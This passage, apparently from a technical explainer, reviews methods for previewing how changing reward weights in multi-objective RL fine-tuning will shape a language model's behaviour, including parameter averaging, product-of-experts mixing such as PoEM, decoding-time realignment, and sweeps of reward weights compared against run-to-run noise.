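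They compared the methods on summaries of news articles, using T5 models with 60 to 770 million parameters. The reward components were factual consistency, ROUGE and a learned measure of summary quality. With two components, CLP's front was mostly better than that of rewarded soups. With three, the experts did better when all the weight was on one component, as expected, since each was trained for exactly that reward. CLP was consistently better at the weightings in between. For 2,000 articles, another language model compared summaries from the largest models, and CLP's win rate was 4.9 points higher than that of rewarded soups. A version of CLP that copies only the attention layers, about a fifth of the parameters, led rewarded soups by 9.5 points.

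The comparison gave every method the same total number of training steps, so with two components each expert got 15,000 steps and CLP got 30,000. Fully trained experts might have done better, but Rame is a co-author of both papers, so the team had little reason to treat rewarded soups unfairly. The experiment shows that CLP finds better trade-offs. It does not show how closely CLP's policy at given weights resembles the one a dedicated run would produce, because the baselines did not include separate runs at intermediate weightings.

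Developers can supply the reward weights to a single model in other ways. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several and adapts them to train a model with adjustable sensitivity to risk. For example, Panacea inserts the reward weights into the model's low-rank adapters, and HoE uses small routing networks to combine adapters that specialize in different preferences.

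Lee and colleagues trained their prompt-conditioned model, MAESTRO, mostly on the weightings that it handled worst. Its responses change with the weights. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it listed several with all the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, it also gave advice about local laws and licenses. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

They also compared MAESTRO with parameter averaging on LLaMA-2-7B, using five random seeds. One baseline was Bone Soups, a variant of rewarded soups that trains its experts on unequal mixtures of the rewards, here 0.7 to 0.3 and the reverse. It then uses those mixtures to calculate λ. If the requested weights are 0.6 and 0.4, solving 0.7λ + 0.3(1 − λ) = 0.6 gives λ = 0.75 for the first expert. Because each expert is trained on a weighted sum of the rewards, the average can reflect differences in scale between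 the components. The table shows each method's weighted reward at the requested weights, averaged over all tested weightings. Higher is better, and the training cost is for the first pair of components.

| Method | GPU-hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 0.976 | 0.995 | 0.329 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 1.124 | 1.232 | 0.645 |
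| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.766 | 0.766 | 0.670 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 1.320 | 1.505 | 0.604 |

Bone Soups beat rewarded soups on all three pairs by much more than the variation between seeds, so training experts on mixed rewards is probably better than training them on pure ones. Conditioning a model on the weights doesn't always help. Panacea, which does this, did worse than rewarded soups on the first two pairs, although Lee and colleagues had to reimplement it and may not have found its best settings. MAESTRO had the highest scores on those pairs, but its inventors ran the test.

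According to Lee and colleagues, MAESTRO matched or exceeded separate runs trained at each weighting. Where it exceeded them, a forecast based on it would have overestimated their rewards. The tests also used a base model from 2023 and responses of at most 128 tokens, so they are weak evidence about parameter averaging in current reasoning models, whose experts may drift much further apart during long runs.

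A developer who has the experts can combine their outputs instead of their parameters. In the captioning experiments by Rame and colleagues, this scored better than parameter averaging but doubled the computation per caption, because both experts had to run. PoEM, which combines output probabilities, has also been compared with parameter averaging.

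## Preview the new policy by combining output probabilities

This preview uses the same experts as parameter averaging, one for each reward component, but doesn't change their parameters. The developer runs all the experts and combines their probabilities for each next token. In theory, the result is exactly the policy that training on the weighted rewards would produce. Hamidieh and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method, PoEM (Product of Experts Mixing), and tested it by training the policies it was supposed to predict.

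### Multiply the experts' probabilities

An expert's log-ratio for a response y is

φₖ(y) = log πₖ(y) − log π_ref(y)

It is positive when training on component k made the response more likely. By the closed-form solution of the KL-penalized objective, an ideally trained expert has φₖ = rₖ/β minus a constant for each prompt. Adding log-ratios therefore adds rewards, and the best policy for a weighted sum of the components is proportional to

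π_ref(y) · exp(Σ αₖφₖ(y))

The composition weight αₖ equals the reward weight wₖ if the experts and the new policy share the same β and each expert was trained on its reward component with a weight of 1. To preview a smaller β as well, the developer multiplies every αₖ by the old β divided by the new one.

PoEM applies this formula one token at a time. Suppose a model has just given an answer, and the next token can end the response or continue it with "because" or "but". (The numbers are invented.)

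| Next token | Reference | Correctness expert | Brevity expert | Mixture, weights 1 and 0.5 | Mixture, weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| end of response | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| "because" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| "but" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

With weights of 1 and 0.5, "because" gets 0.30 × (0.60/0.30) × (0.10/0.30)^0.5 = 0.346. The same calculation gives 0.379 and 0.071 for the other two tokens, and dividing by the total of 0.797 gives the probabilities in the table. Doubling the brevity weight raises the chance of stopping from 48% to 66%. The mixture produces "but" less often than either expert does, because training lowered its probability in both.

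Multiplying probabilities can also find a compromise that both experts rarely give. In the toy problem from the previous section, three responses scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), and parameter averaging missed the third. If the reference policy produces all three equally often and β is 0.1, each expert gives the third response 8% of the time. Multiplying the experts' probabilities with equal weights raises this to 86%, the same as the optimal policy for equally weighted rewards.

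Combining output probabilities works only with a KL penalty. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that without a suitable penalty, no method that uses only the experts can guarantee a good result for the weighted reward.

### Fit the mixture to a new reward

A developer who only changes the weights of existing components already knows the composition weights. For a new component, PoEM estimates them in four steps:

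1. Score a calibration set. Take a few hundred prompts with about four responses each, sampled from the reference policy or the experts. Score every response with the new reward, and subtract each prompt's average.
2. Fit the composition weights by regression. The scores to predict are those from step 1. The predictors are either the old components' scores for the same responses or the experts' log-ratios, again minus each prompt's average. The second option works even if the developer has the experts but not the reward functions behind them.
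3. Compute the coverage score on prompts left out of the fit. Coverage is the share of the new reward's variation between responses to the same prompt that the fitted combination of log-ratios explains. It is 1 for a perfect fit and can be negative for a bad one.
4. Combine the next-token probabilities with the fitted weights, and sample responses.

About 100 prompts were enough to fit the weights in the experiments. Weights fitted on 100 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with those from 323 prompts, where 1 means identical proportions. With 25 prompts, the similarity was 0.74 to 0.85.

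How good a given coverage score is depends on β. Hamidieh and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the ideal mixture and the true optimum is approximately

(unexplained variance of the new reward) / 2β²

If the new reward has a standard deviation of 1 within prompts, a coverage of 0.9 leaves a variance of 0.1 unexplained. The divergence is then about 0.2 at β = 0.5 and 0.8 at β = 0.25. With a weak penalty, a small error in fitting the reward can produce a noticeably different policy.

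This approximation can fail badly if the mixture sometimes produces a high-scoring response that the calibration set lacks. A rare exploit of the new reward would cause this failure without lowering the coverage score.

### Experts that stopped short of the optimum

Real experts are not exact optima, but without normalization, stopping early acts like a larger β. Adding the experts' log-ratios therefore still gives the right policy if the experts and the weighted run all stop after the same number of steps. This works only if the runs fall short of their optima by the same factor, which is less likely when one component is much harder to learn than another.

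Regression on log-ratios, by contrast, compensates for early stopping. If every expert has moved only halfway to its optimum, the regression doubles the composition weights, and so predicts the optimum instead of a run that also stops early. In the experiments, the researchers scaled the fitted weights to sum to one, which removes the doubling. As a result, the fitted mixture, like a parameter average, can't show the effect of doubling every reward weight.

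### Token by token or whole responses

The formula describes probabilities of whole responses, which nobody can normalize exactly because there are too many possible responses. PoEM instead normalizes at each token, which can give different probabilities.

Suppose two experts, each with a composition weight of 0.5, both start a response with A 80% of the time and with B 20% of the time. After B, they continue identically. After A, the first expert continues with X 99% of the time and with Y 1% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Combining their probabilities over whole responses gives B a 56% chance, because every response that starts with A is very unlikely under one of the experts. Combining them token by token gives B only a 20% chance, because the first token is chosen before the experts disagree.

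Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with the small model GPT-2 in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They multiplied the model's probabilities under the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying token by token gave too much probability to vague completions such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The token-by-token product had a correlation of only 0.09 with the model's probabilities under a prompt that asked for a physicist and author, compared with 0.96 for the product of whole-response probabilities.

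Hamidieh and colleagues tested how much PoEM's results change when its samples are reweighted to match the whole-response formula. They tested three combined rewards at two mixture strengths each. The two distributions differed considerably for mixtures of eight experts, but the average reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. The whole-response version was further from the trained policy in all six cases. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), which combines one model's predictions after different chains of reasoning, also found that a whole-response correction mostly changed the surface form of answers.

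The output probabilities of experts fine-tuned from the same model probably differ less than GPT-2's do under two different prompts. But the responses in the PoEM check had at most 96 tokens. The experts have many more chances to diverge in a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens, so the effect on reward may not stay small.

### Restore the strength that normalization removes

Some training methods discard the scale of the reward. Under group normalization, a policy trained on an average of several components gets updates as large as those of a policy trained on one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse responses, ignores how much better one response is than the other. With either method, the combined policy moves about as far from the reference as each expert did.

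The average of the experts' log-ratios does not, because it shrinks when they are weakly correlated, much as a parameter average does. An uncorrected mixture would therefore predict too small a change. PoEM multiplies the combined log-ratio by a strength γ, which has the same effect on whole responses as dividing β by γ. With composition weights scaled so that their absolute values sum to one, the correction is

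γ² = (weighted average of the experts' squared log-ratio sizes) / (squared size of the combined log-ratio)

For two equally weighted experts whose log-ratios have the same size and a correlation of ρ, this gives γ = √(2/(1 + ρ)). The strength γ is 1.41 at ρ = 0, 1.15 at ρ = 0.5 and 1 for identical experts.

The correction helped most with larger mixtures. With four or more components, it closed most of the gap in reward between the mixture and the trained policy for experts trained with GRPO, and about half of the gap for those trained with DPO. The researchers left γ at 1 for PPO with the KL penalty inside the reward, because that method keeps the reward's scale.

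The researchers were less consistent on mathematics, where they used the corrected strength even though training did not divide by the standard deviation. Under the theory, γ should have been 1. A developer who has already completed one weighted training run could instead choose the γ that best reproduces its result and reuse that value for other weightings. The researchers did not test this approach, which is similar to estimating κ from an earlier pair of runs.

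### Compare the mixtures with trained policies

The experiments used low-rank adapters on Qwen3-0.6B, and on Qwen3-1.7B for tool calling. One set of 20 experts was trained with GRPO on 20 simple text measures, such as vocabulary diversity, formality and readability. A second set was trained on the same measures with DPO, and further experts were trained with PPO on reward models.

For each set, Hamidieh and colleagues trained new policies on weighted sums of 2 to 16 components and compared them with the mixtures. The reward error in the table is 0 when the mixture gains as much reward over the reference policy as the trained policy does, and 1 when the mixture gains none. Relative KL is the distance from the mixture's token probabilities to the trained policy's, divided by the distance from the reference policy's to the trained policy's. A relative KL below 1 means the mixture is a better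 forecast than assuming that training changes nothing. The table gives medians for both measures.

| Experts | Combined rewards | Error, fitted weights | Error, true weights | Relative KL, true weights | Closer than reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text measures, GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| 20 text measures, DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| 4 reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
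| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

Two training runs on the same reward also differ, which limits how accurate any forecast can be. For nine of the GRPO rewards, the researchers trained a second policy with a different random seed. The second policies had the same median reward error as PoEM but were more accurate on six of the nine rewards. For DPO, second runs had a median error of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for PoEM with the true weights.

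Reward alone is a poor test because a mixture can earn a similar reward to the trained policy while producing different text. In the DPO row, the mixtures gained about the right amount of reward, but on 19 of 32 targets their token probabilities were no closer to the trained policy's than the reference policy's were.

On the GRPO rewards, using only the expert with the largest weight gave about the same reward error as PoEM. Some of these reward sums had one dominant component, and in those cases a single expert is a good forecast.

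The mathematics experiment is closest to a developer's usual question because it varied the weights of two components developers commonly care about, correctness and length. The researchers trained one expert on each. The length reward gave a full score to answers of up to 433 tokens and zero to answers of 866 or more. They then trained three policies with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.8. For all three, PoEM predicted accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark to within 1.3 percentage points and average length to within 15 tokens. The better single expert was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

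Tool calling was harder to preview, and no single rule for setting the mixture's strength matched both the reward and the reasoning length. One expert was trained to make correct calls, scored from −3 to 3, and the other to keep the reasoning before the call to at most 168 words. At a short-reasoning weight of 0.25, the trained policy and the mixture wrote reasoning of similar length. At the two largest weights, 2.263 and 4, the uncorrected mixture matched the trained policy's reward, but its reasoning was too short. With the weights scaled to sum to one and the corrected strength, the mixture was closer to the trained policy than either expert was at every weight, but it gained less of the reward as the weight rose.

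### When the combined run fails to learn

The researchers also excluded some tool-calling runs from their targets. In these runs, they trained on correctness plus a format check, and the policy failed to learn the format within 100 steps, although an expert trained on format alone did learn it. A mixture that included the format expert would probably have followed the format, and so would have predicted the policy's behavior incorrectly. Leaving these runs out makes PoEM's results look better than a developer should expect.

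The failure resembles the 0% format rate in the GDPO experiments, where training also left out the division by the standard deviation. As with parameter averaging, training the components separately removes the competition between them, which a forecaster needs to observe. A forecaster would get a warning from measuring each component's influence under the combined reward, but not from the mixture.

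*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as an advantage. Its method, PRISM, uses one model with a separate prefix (a short set of trained inputs) for each component and another for undesirable responses. PRISM combines the resulting token probabilities during both training and use. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model followed the required format 81% of the time with PRISM and 17% with GRPO on the summed reward.

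PRISM changes more than how rewards are combined, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining policies. Still, it shows that a combined policy can differ greatly from an ordinary weighted run, and here it would be a misleading preview of the GRPO run.

### Rewards that no expert trained on

A developer who adds a new component has no expert for it. To test this case, Hamidieh and colleagues left out each expert in turn and predicted it from the others, using only its reward's scores on the calibration set. They did this for the two sets of 20 text measures and for ten varied reward models. The table separates rewards with high coverage from those with low coverage. Recovery is the median share of the left-out expert's reward gain that the mixture achieved.

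| Experts | Recovery, high coverage | Recovery, low coverage | Closer than reference, high | Closer than reference, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 text measures, GRPO | 0.55 | 0.22 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 11 |
| 20 text measures, DPO | 0.69 | 0.29 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 11 |
| 10 reward models, PPO | 0.60 | 0.43 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Coverage was useful for rejecting bad forecasts. The researchers counted a forecast as failed if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained expert than the reference policy was. Of the forecasts with high coverage, 3 of 23 failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage. Even the high-coverage forecasts typically missed a third or more of the gain, so these forecasts are much rougher than those for new weights on old components.

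Recovery stayed poor in the low-coverage cases even at higher strength. For the GRPO experts, increasing γ from 0.5 to 2 raised median recovery from 0.18 to 0.64 when coverage was high, but only to 0.26 when it was low. Raising γ only amplifies what the experts learned, so it can't add a relevant change they never learned.

Also, no single threshold for the score works in every case. The researchers used 0.3 for the text measures, which they chose after an earlier test on the same experts. All ten reward models scored below 0.3, so for these the researchers split the group at the median and used a variant of the score that first removes average differences between the experts' responses. They had chosen this variant before producing the mixtures. Its rank correlation with recovery was 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary score. In a separate set of four reward models, both versions of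 the score were below 0.12 for every held-out model, yet PoEM recovered 56% to 83% of the gain because the reward models largely agreed with one another.

Simple baselines were competitive on the ten reward models. PoEM's median recovery was 0.56, compared with 0.50 for giving the other nine experts equal weights and 0.44 for using only the expert with the largest fitted weight. Sampling 16 responses from the reference policy and keeping the highest-scoring one reached 0.60, but this method has to score every candidate with the new reward and doesn't produce a policy the developer can run without the scorer.

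The best result came from predicting the effect of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A mixture of five experts trained on smaller reward models from the same family recovered all of the reward gain. On 325 of 347 prompts, the mixture was closer to the trained policy than a second training run was. But this was an easy case, because the best of the smaller reward models explained 84% of the large one's variation within prompts. A mixture of nine experts trained on reward models from other groups recovered only 60% of the gain. Pooling all 14 experts recovered 88%, less than the best-weighted expert did alone.

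### Policies vary in fewer directions than rewards

Hamidieh and colleagues partly explained why old experts can predict a new reward that isn't a weighted sum of the old ones by counting the effective number of directions in which rewards and log-ratios vary. If a share pᵢ of the variance lies along direction i, the effective number is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). This gives 2 when two directions have equal shares and about 1.4 when the shares are 90% and 10%.

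The log-ratios of the 20 GRPO experts had about half as many effective directions as the rewards. The experts' parameter changes were nearly perpendicular to one another, so changes that look unrelated can still produce related behavior. For the ten reward models, the other nine experts' log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the held-out expert's log-ratio, while the other nine rewards explained 50% of the variation in its reward.

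So a good mixture usually existed, but finding it without the trained policy was harder. The 88% came from fitting the mixture directly to the held-out expert, while forecasts made without that expert recovered only a little over half of its reward gain.

The researchers suggest that there may be only a few changes to the reference policy that training can easily amplify, or that different rewards may encourage some of the same useful behaviors. Short training could also contribute, because it leaves a policy little time to develop changes specific to one reward. The gap was smaller on responses from the experts themselves (6.1 directions against 8.0 for the ten reward models). For the set of four reward models, it appeared only on responses from the reference policy.

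### Earlier tests on larger models

PoEM's largest policy had 1.7 billion parameters, but Shi and colleagues had already applied the same kind of mixture to models with 7 to 13 billion, in a method they call multi-objective decoding (MOD). The user sets composition weights that sum to one, and the decoder picks the token with the highest combined probability.

They trained LLaMA-2-7B experts with PPO and compared MOD with rewarded soups and with models trained on the weighted rewards. For summaries scored on quality and faithfulness, MOD's front was generally better than both. For a chat assistant, MOD beat rewarded soups on every pair of components, but the models trained on the weighted rewards offered better trade-offs between harmlessness and humor. With three equally weighted components, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than parameter averaging's. As in the tests of parameter averaging,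 these comparisons of fronts don't show whether a mixture matches the model trained at the same weights. PoEM's main additions are a test of that match and a way to fit the weights.

MOD also works when one expert's weight is negative. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, parameter averaging produced a model that repeated a single word, while MOD produced readable and more harmful answers. A developer could use such a mixture to see what behavior a reward component had been preventing.

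A mixture's behavior need not lie between the experts' behavior. Shi and colleagues combined three models tuned for coding, safety and general quality, which individually solved 42%, 26% and 27% of the problems on a coding benchmark. A nearly equal mixture solved 22%, but a mixture with 75% of the weight on the coding model solved 45%. In *EMORL* (2025), merging experts' token predictions gave worse results than merging their internal representations and made the text less fluent, so it makes sense to read a mixture's responses before trusting its scores.

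Other methods preview a new β from a single expert. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, combine the expert's logits with those of the reference policy:

λ · expert logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits

If the expert was trained with coefficient β, the mixture approximates a model trained with β/λ. In the token example, setting λ = 2 raises the brevity expert's probability of stopping from 80% to 94%, which is roughly what training with half the β would produce.

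Liu and colleagues compared this method, DeRa, with newly trained models. In a toy task that rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, both gave similar rewards and length distributions. In a more realistic summarization task, the researchers varied λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to lowering β from 0.2 to 0.01. A larger language model judged the summaries, and its preferences were generally similar for DeRa and the trained models. DeRa correctly indicated that lowering β below the original 0.1 would improve the summaries.

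Large values of λ were less reliable in other tasks. When rewriting arguments as prose, a model at λ = 2 invented less content than it did near the reference policy, but at λ = 5 it copied the input and inserted stray text. These failures could be a real effect of a low β or an error introduced by the mixture, and only a training run at that β can show which. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* (2025) derives the same relation for image generators and confirms it on a one-dimensional toy distribution, where the correct answer is known.

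### Small experiments and several models at once

The PoEM results come from a September 2026 preprint by the team that invented the method. The team trained the GRPO experts for text measures for only 28 steps and evaluated them on 30 prompts, with responses of up to 96 tokens. The PPO runs lasted 232 steps, and the math and tool-calling runs lasted 100. The team turned off reasoning except for tool calling. Short runs keep policies fairly close to the reference, which favors any method that adds up separate changes. Nobody has yet shown comparable accuracy for a large reasoning model after thousands of steps, especially one trained without a KL penalty.

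The preview saves computation only if the experts already exist or the developer wants to try many weightings. Training the experts takes one run per component, so the preview starts to save computation at the third weighting with two components and at the 21st with 20.

Previewing the policy this way can also save calls to an expensive scorer. A PPO run of 232 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, scores about 59,000 responses. A calibration set of 300 prompts, with four responses per prompt from each of five experts, requires scoring 6,000.

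Generating text takes more computation and memory than usual because every expert, and usually the reference policy, must process each token. DeRa roughly doubles the time and memory, and a mixture of 16 experts may need 17 models. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory by letting the models share most of their parameters. Running the models as one batch, as PRISM does with its prefixes, keeps the delay per token close to that of a single model, but the total computation still grows with the number of models.

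Generating a few hundred preview responses this way usually takes little compute compared with a training run. That advantage disappears for a model in daily use, so a developer can then train a single model to imitate the mixture's token probabilities, as *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) does for changes in β. Liu and colleagues suggest searching with the mixture and then training only at the most promising settings. Those training runs also test whether the mixture's forecast was accurate.

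## Train a sweep of reward weights and compare it with run-to-run noise

The most direct way to learn what a reward weight does is to run a sweep. The developer trains several models, changing only that weight, and measures the same behaviors in each. However, two runs with identical settings also produce different models, because training samples responses at random. The developer needs to know how large these chance differences are before attributing a difference in behavior to the weight.

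### Choose the weights and hold the rest fixed

The easiest sweep to interpret varies one weight around its current value. *OpenJarvis* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that run on personal devices, tested three values for each of four reward weights while keeping the other three at their defaults. The weights guided an automated search for a good system configuration instead of reinforcement learning, but the same design can be used for both. The paper also didn't rescale the weights to sum to one. In reinforcement learning, leaving them unscaled could change the reward's size relative to the KL penalty.

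Evenly spaced weights can waste runs. Suppose two uncorrelated components have the same spread and one keeps a weight of 1. Lowering the other weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 reduces that component's influence from 0.71 to 0.60, 0.45 and 0.24. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the influence to 0.89, but raising it further to 4 adds only another 0.08. A developer can first calculate influences from logged rewards, then pick weights that change them noticeably. A run with the weight at zero shows whether the trend among positive weights continues when the component is removed.

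The algorithm, normalization rule, starting model, training data and number of steps should stay the same across the sweep. A different algorithm can reverse the effect of a reward multiplier, as it did in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, provides a good template for a controlled comparison. Its runs differed only in the rule being tested and the random seed, which sets the random choices during training.

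Besides the records needed to measure influence, the developer should log the behaviors in the forecast, the share of invalid or cut-off responses, and the KL divergence from the reference policy, ideally at several checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its correctness score began to fall after about 400 of 500 steps, so measurements at steps 400 and 500 would have given different results for the same reward weights.

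### Repeat the current setting

To measure the noise, a developer can repeat the current setting with different seeds and compute the standard deviation s of each behavior. Two repeats are far too few. A single run at a new weight would have to differ from their average by 15.6 times s to fall outside the range expected for 95% of identical runs. The threshold drops to 5.0 times s with three repeats and 3.0 times s with five. (This assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and is equally large at both weights.)

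Five runs at the current weight and one at each of three new weights would therefore detect only large effects. One MMDynOpt-Agent run took 687 GPU-hours, so eight runs of that length would take about 5,500 GPU-hours.

Detecting smaller effects requires repeated runs at the new weights too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, a developer needs roughly 16(s/d)² runs per setting, where s is the run-to-run standard deviation. If s is 1 point and d is 2 points, the formula gives four runs, but five or six is safer because s is uncertain. Halving d quadruples the number of runs needed.

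It is easy to mistake noise for an effect. In *OpenJarvis*, the weight on accuracy mattered most of the four, with a difference of 3.4 percentage points on a coding benchmark between its best and worst values. Across three seeds, final accuracy had an average standard deviation of 1.4 points. Three identical runs with that much noise would differ by 2.4 points from best to worst on average, so chance could explain much of the 3.4. (The 1.4 is an average over several benchmarks, and the coding benchmark may be more or less noisy.)

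Testing each model on more prompts reduces measurement error but doesn't reduce the differences between training runs. The assumption that results follow a bell curve also fails when some runs collapse. If one run in five collapses at some weight, three runs at that weight will all avoid collapse about half the time. Results from each run are therefore more useful than an average alone.

### Compare the forecast with two simpler ones

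The developer should write down the forecast before training and then compare its errors with those of two simpler methods. The first predicts no change from the current setting. The second interpolates linearly between the results at the lowest and highest weights. Because it uses the results of those two runs, the comparison is fair only if the forecaster has also seen them.

A simple score is the average absolute error over the new weights. Even a perfect forecast of a setting's average will miss a single run by about 0.8 times s, so a forecaster can't expect smaller errors. If the forecast gives 80% ranges, about 80% of the results should fall inside them.

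We can test the two simple methods on a sweep that Liu and colleagues ran in their GDPO experiments. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems for 500 steps. One reward component was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The table gives the percentage of overlong responses on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam. Its last two columns give each simple method's average error, in percentage points, at the two middle weights. In the "correct only" rows, only correct answers can earn the length reward.

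| Algorithm and length reward | Weight 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Error, no change | Error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, any answer | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| GDPO, any answer | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO, correct only | 29.2 | 38.3 | 43.8 | 51.2 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| GDPO, correct only | 12.3 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 19.7 | 9.5 |

### Halving the length weight changed little

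With the original length reward, cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only the cut to 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then the share stayed below 5%, compared with 85.6% before training. Predicting no change at 0.75 and 0.5 would have been at least as accurate as predicting a linear change.

The small differences are hard to interpret. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and Liu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each, so 1.3 points is about six answers out of 480. With GDPO, the rise from 0.8% to 3.9% is about 15 more answers over the length limit, which could all come from one problem. That explanation is less likely because the same model also exceeded the limit more often on the four other benchmarks. But Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this sweep, so there is no estimate of its run-to-run noise.

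The length weight may have affected accuracy more steadily than it affected length. As the weight fell, AIME accuracy with GRPO rose almost linearly, from 50.2% to 51.2%, 52.1% and 53.3%. With GDPO, it went from 53.1% to 54.4%, 53.8% and 54.7%. In the SA-MRPO tests on another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, average accuracy over four benchmarks varied by about one point between runs, and accuracy on AIME, a single 30-problem exam, should vary more. The changes between successive weights are therefore too small to trust, although the overall rise with GRPO may be real.

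Liu and colleagues attribute the weak effect on length to the length reward being easier than the correctness reward. The model learns the easier reward first, almost regardless of its weight. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Once nearly every response is short enough, the length scores hardly differ between responses to the same prompt, so changing their weight has little effect.

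Group normalization may also contribute. When all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, it rescales the reward differences caused by length to the same size whatever the length weight, so a weight of 0.25 favors short responses as strongly as a weight of 1.

### Pay for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues then changed the length reward so that a response received it only if its answer was also correct. With equal weights, the original reward gives a short wrong answer the same total as a long correct one. The conditioned reward gives a wrong answer nothing at any length weight, so if every response to a hard problem is wrong, short responses no longer score higher than long ones.

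This makes the length reward at least as hard to earn as correctness, so the model can't collect it early by giving short wrong answers. Correctness dipped only slightly at the start of training. The share of overlong AIME responses also changed much more with the weight. With GRPO, that share rose from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell, and a straight line between the end points predicted the two middle values with an average error of 0.9 percentage points.

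Liu and colleagues describe the conditioned reward as more predictable for both algorithms, but this is only partly true for GDPO. Its overlong share rose by almost 20 points when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, then by less than one point over the rest of the range. A straight line missed the measured shares by 9.5 points on average. The overlong share was lowest at weight 1 on all five benchmarks, so a few unusual AIME problems can't explain the jump. But all five tests used the same trained model, so one unusual run could explain it. Repeating the run at weight 1 would be the best use of additional compute.

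Changing the condition had a much larger effect than changing the weight. At a weight of 1, the new condition raised the share of overlong AIME responses from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with GDPO. Adding such a condition introduces a new component, so a forecast fitted to the old weight sweep no longer applies. The longer responses also brought some benefit, as AIME accuracy with GDPO at a weight of 1 rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%.

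A sweep should track several behaviors because even when a weight's effect on the rewarded behavior is easy to predict, its side effects may not be. In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues added a third reward component for programs that ran without errors, which amounts to raising its weight from zero. With GRPO, the share of faulty programs on the CodeContests benchmark fell from 14.1% to 3.9%, but the share of overlong responses rose from 14.2% to 19.3%. On Codeforces problems, faults also fell, from 7.0% to 2.5%, but overlong responses became slightly rarer.

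### Two identical rewards produced different models

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) compared reward weights in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, and their comparison happened to include a measure of noise. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. The reward had three components, each between 0 and 1. Syntax measured how well a diagram followed 16 modeling rules, readability combined 15 measures of complexity, and fidelity compared the diagram with a reference. An output that wasn't a valid diagram received −1.

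Rombach and colleagues tested six reward configurations. Three gave one component three times the weight of each of the others. A fourth used equal weights but gave invalid outputs 0 instead of −1. The last two were mathematically identical, with equal weights and the −1 penalty, but their code was written separately. They trained both models with every configuration from two starting points, the original model and a copy fine-tuned on example diagrams. They used GSPO, which normalizes rewards within each group of responses, as GRPO does. Each group had four responses.

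The table gives the average syntax score of the valid diagrams, with the number of valid diagrams out of 105 in brackets.

| Reward | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, original | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, first version | 0.869 (101) | 0.839 (39) | 0.876 (101) | 0.895 (87) |
| Equal weights, second version | 0.926 (102) | 0.664 (88) | 0.888 (101) | 0.875 (94) |
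| Equal weights, no penalty | 0.917 (99) | 0.850 (76) | 0.750 (104) | 0.784 (97) |
| Triple weight on syntax | 0.662 (82) | 0.769 (26) | 0.881 (99) | 0.898 (90) |
| Triple weight on readability | 0.871 (82) | 0.836 (83) | 0.812 (102) | 0.869 (88) |
| Triple weight on fidelity | 0.801 (38) | 0.867 (93) | 0.816 (92) | 0.928 (96) |

Rombach and colleagues conclude that equal weights work best, based mainly on the fine-tuned models and the second equal-weight version. For Llama, extra weight on any component lowered that component's score. Syntax fell from 0.926 to 0.662, readability from 0.934 to 0.813, and fidelity from 0.594 to 0.564.

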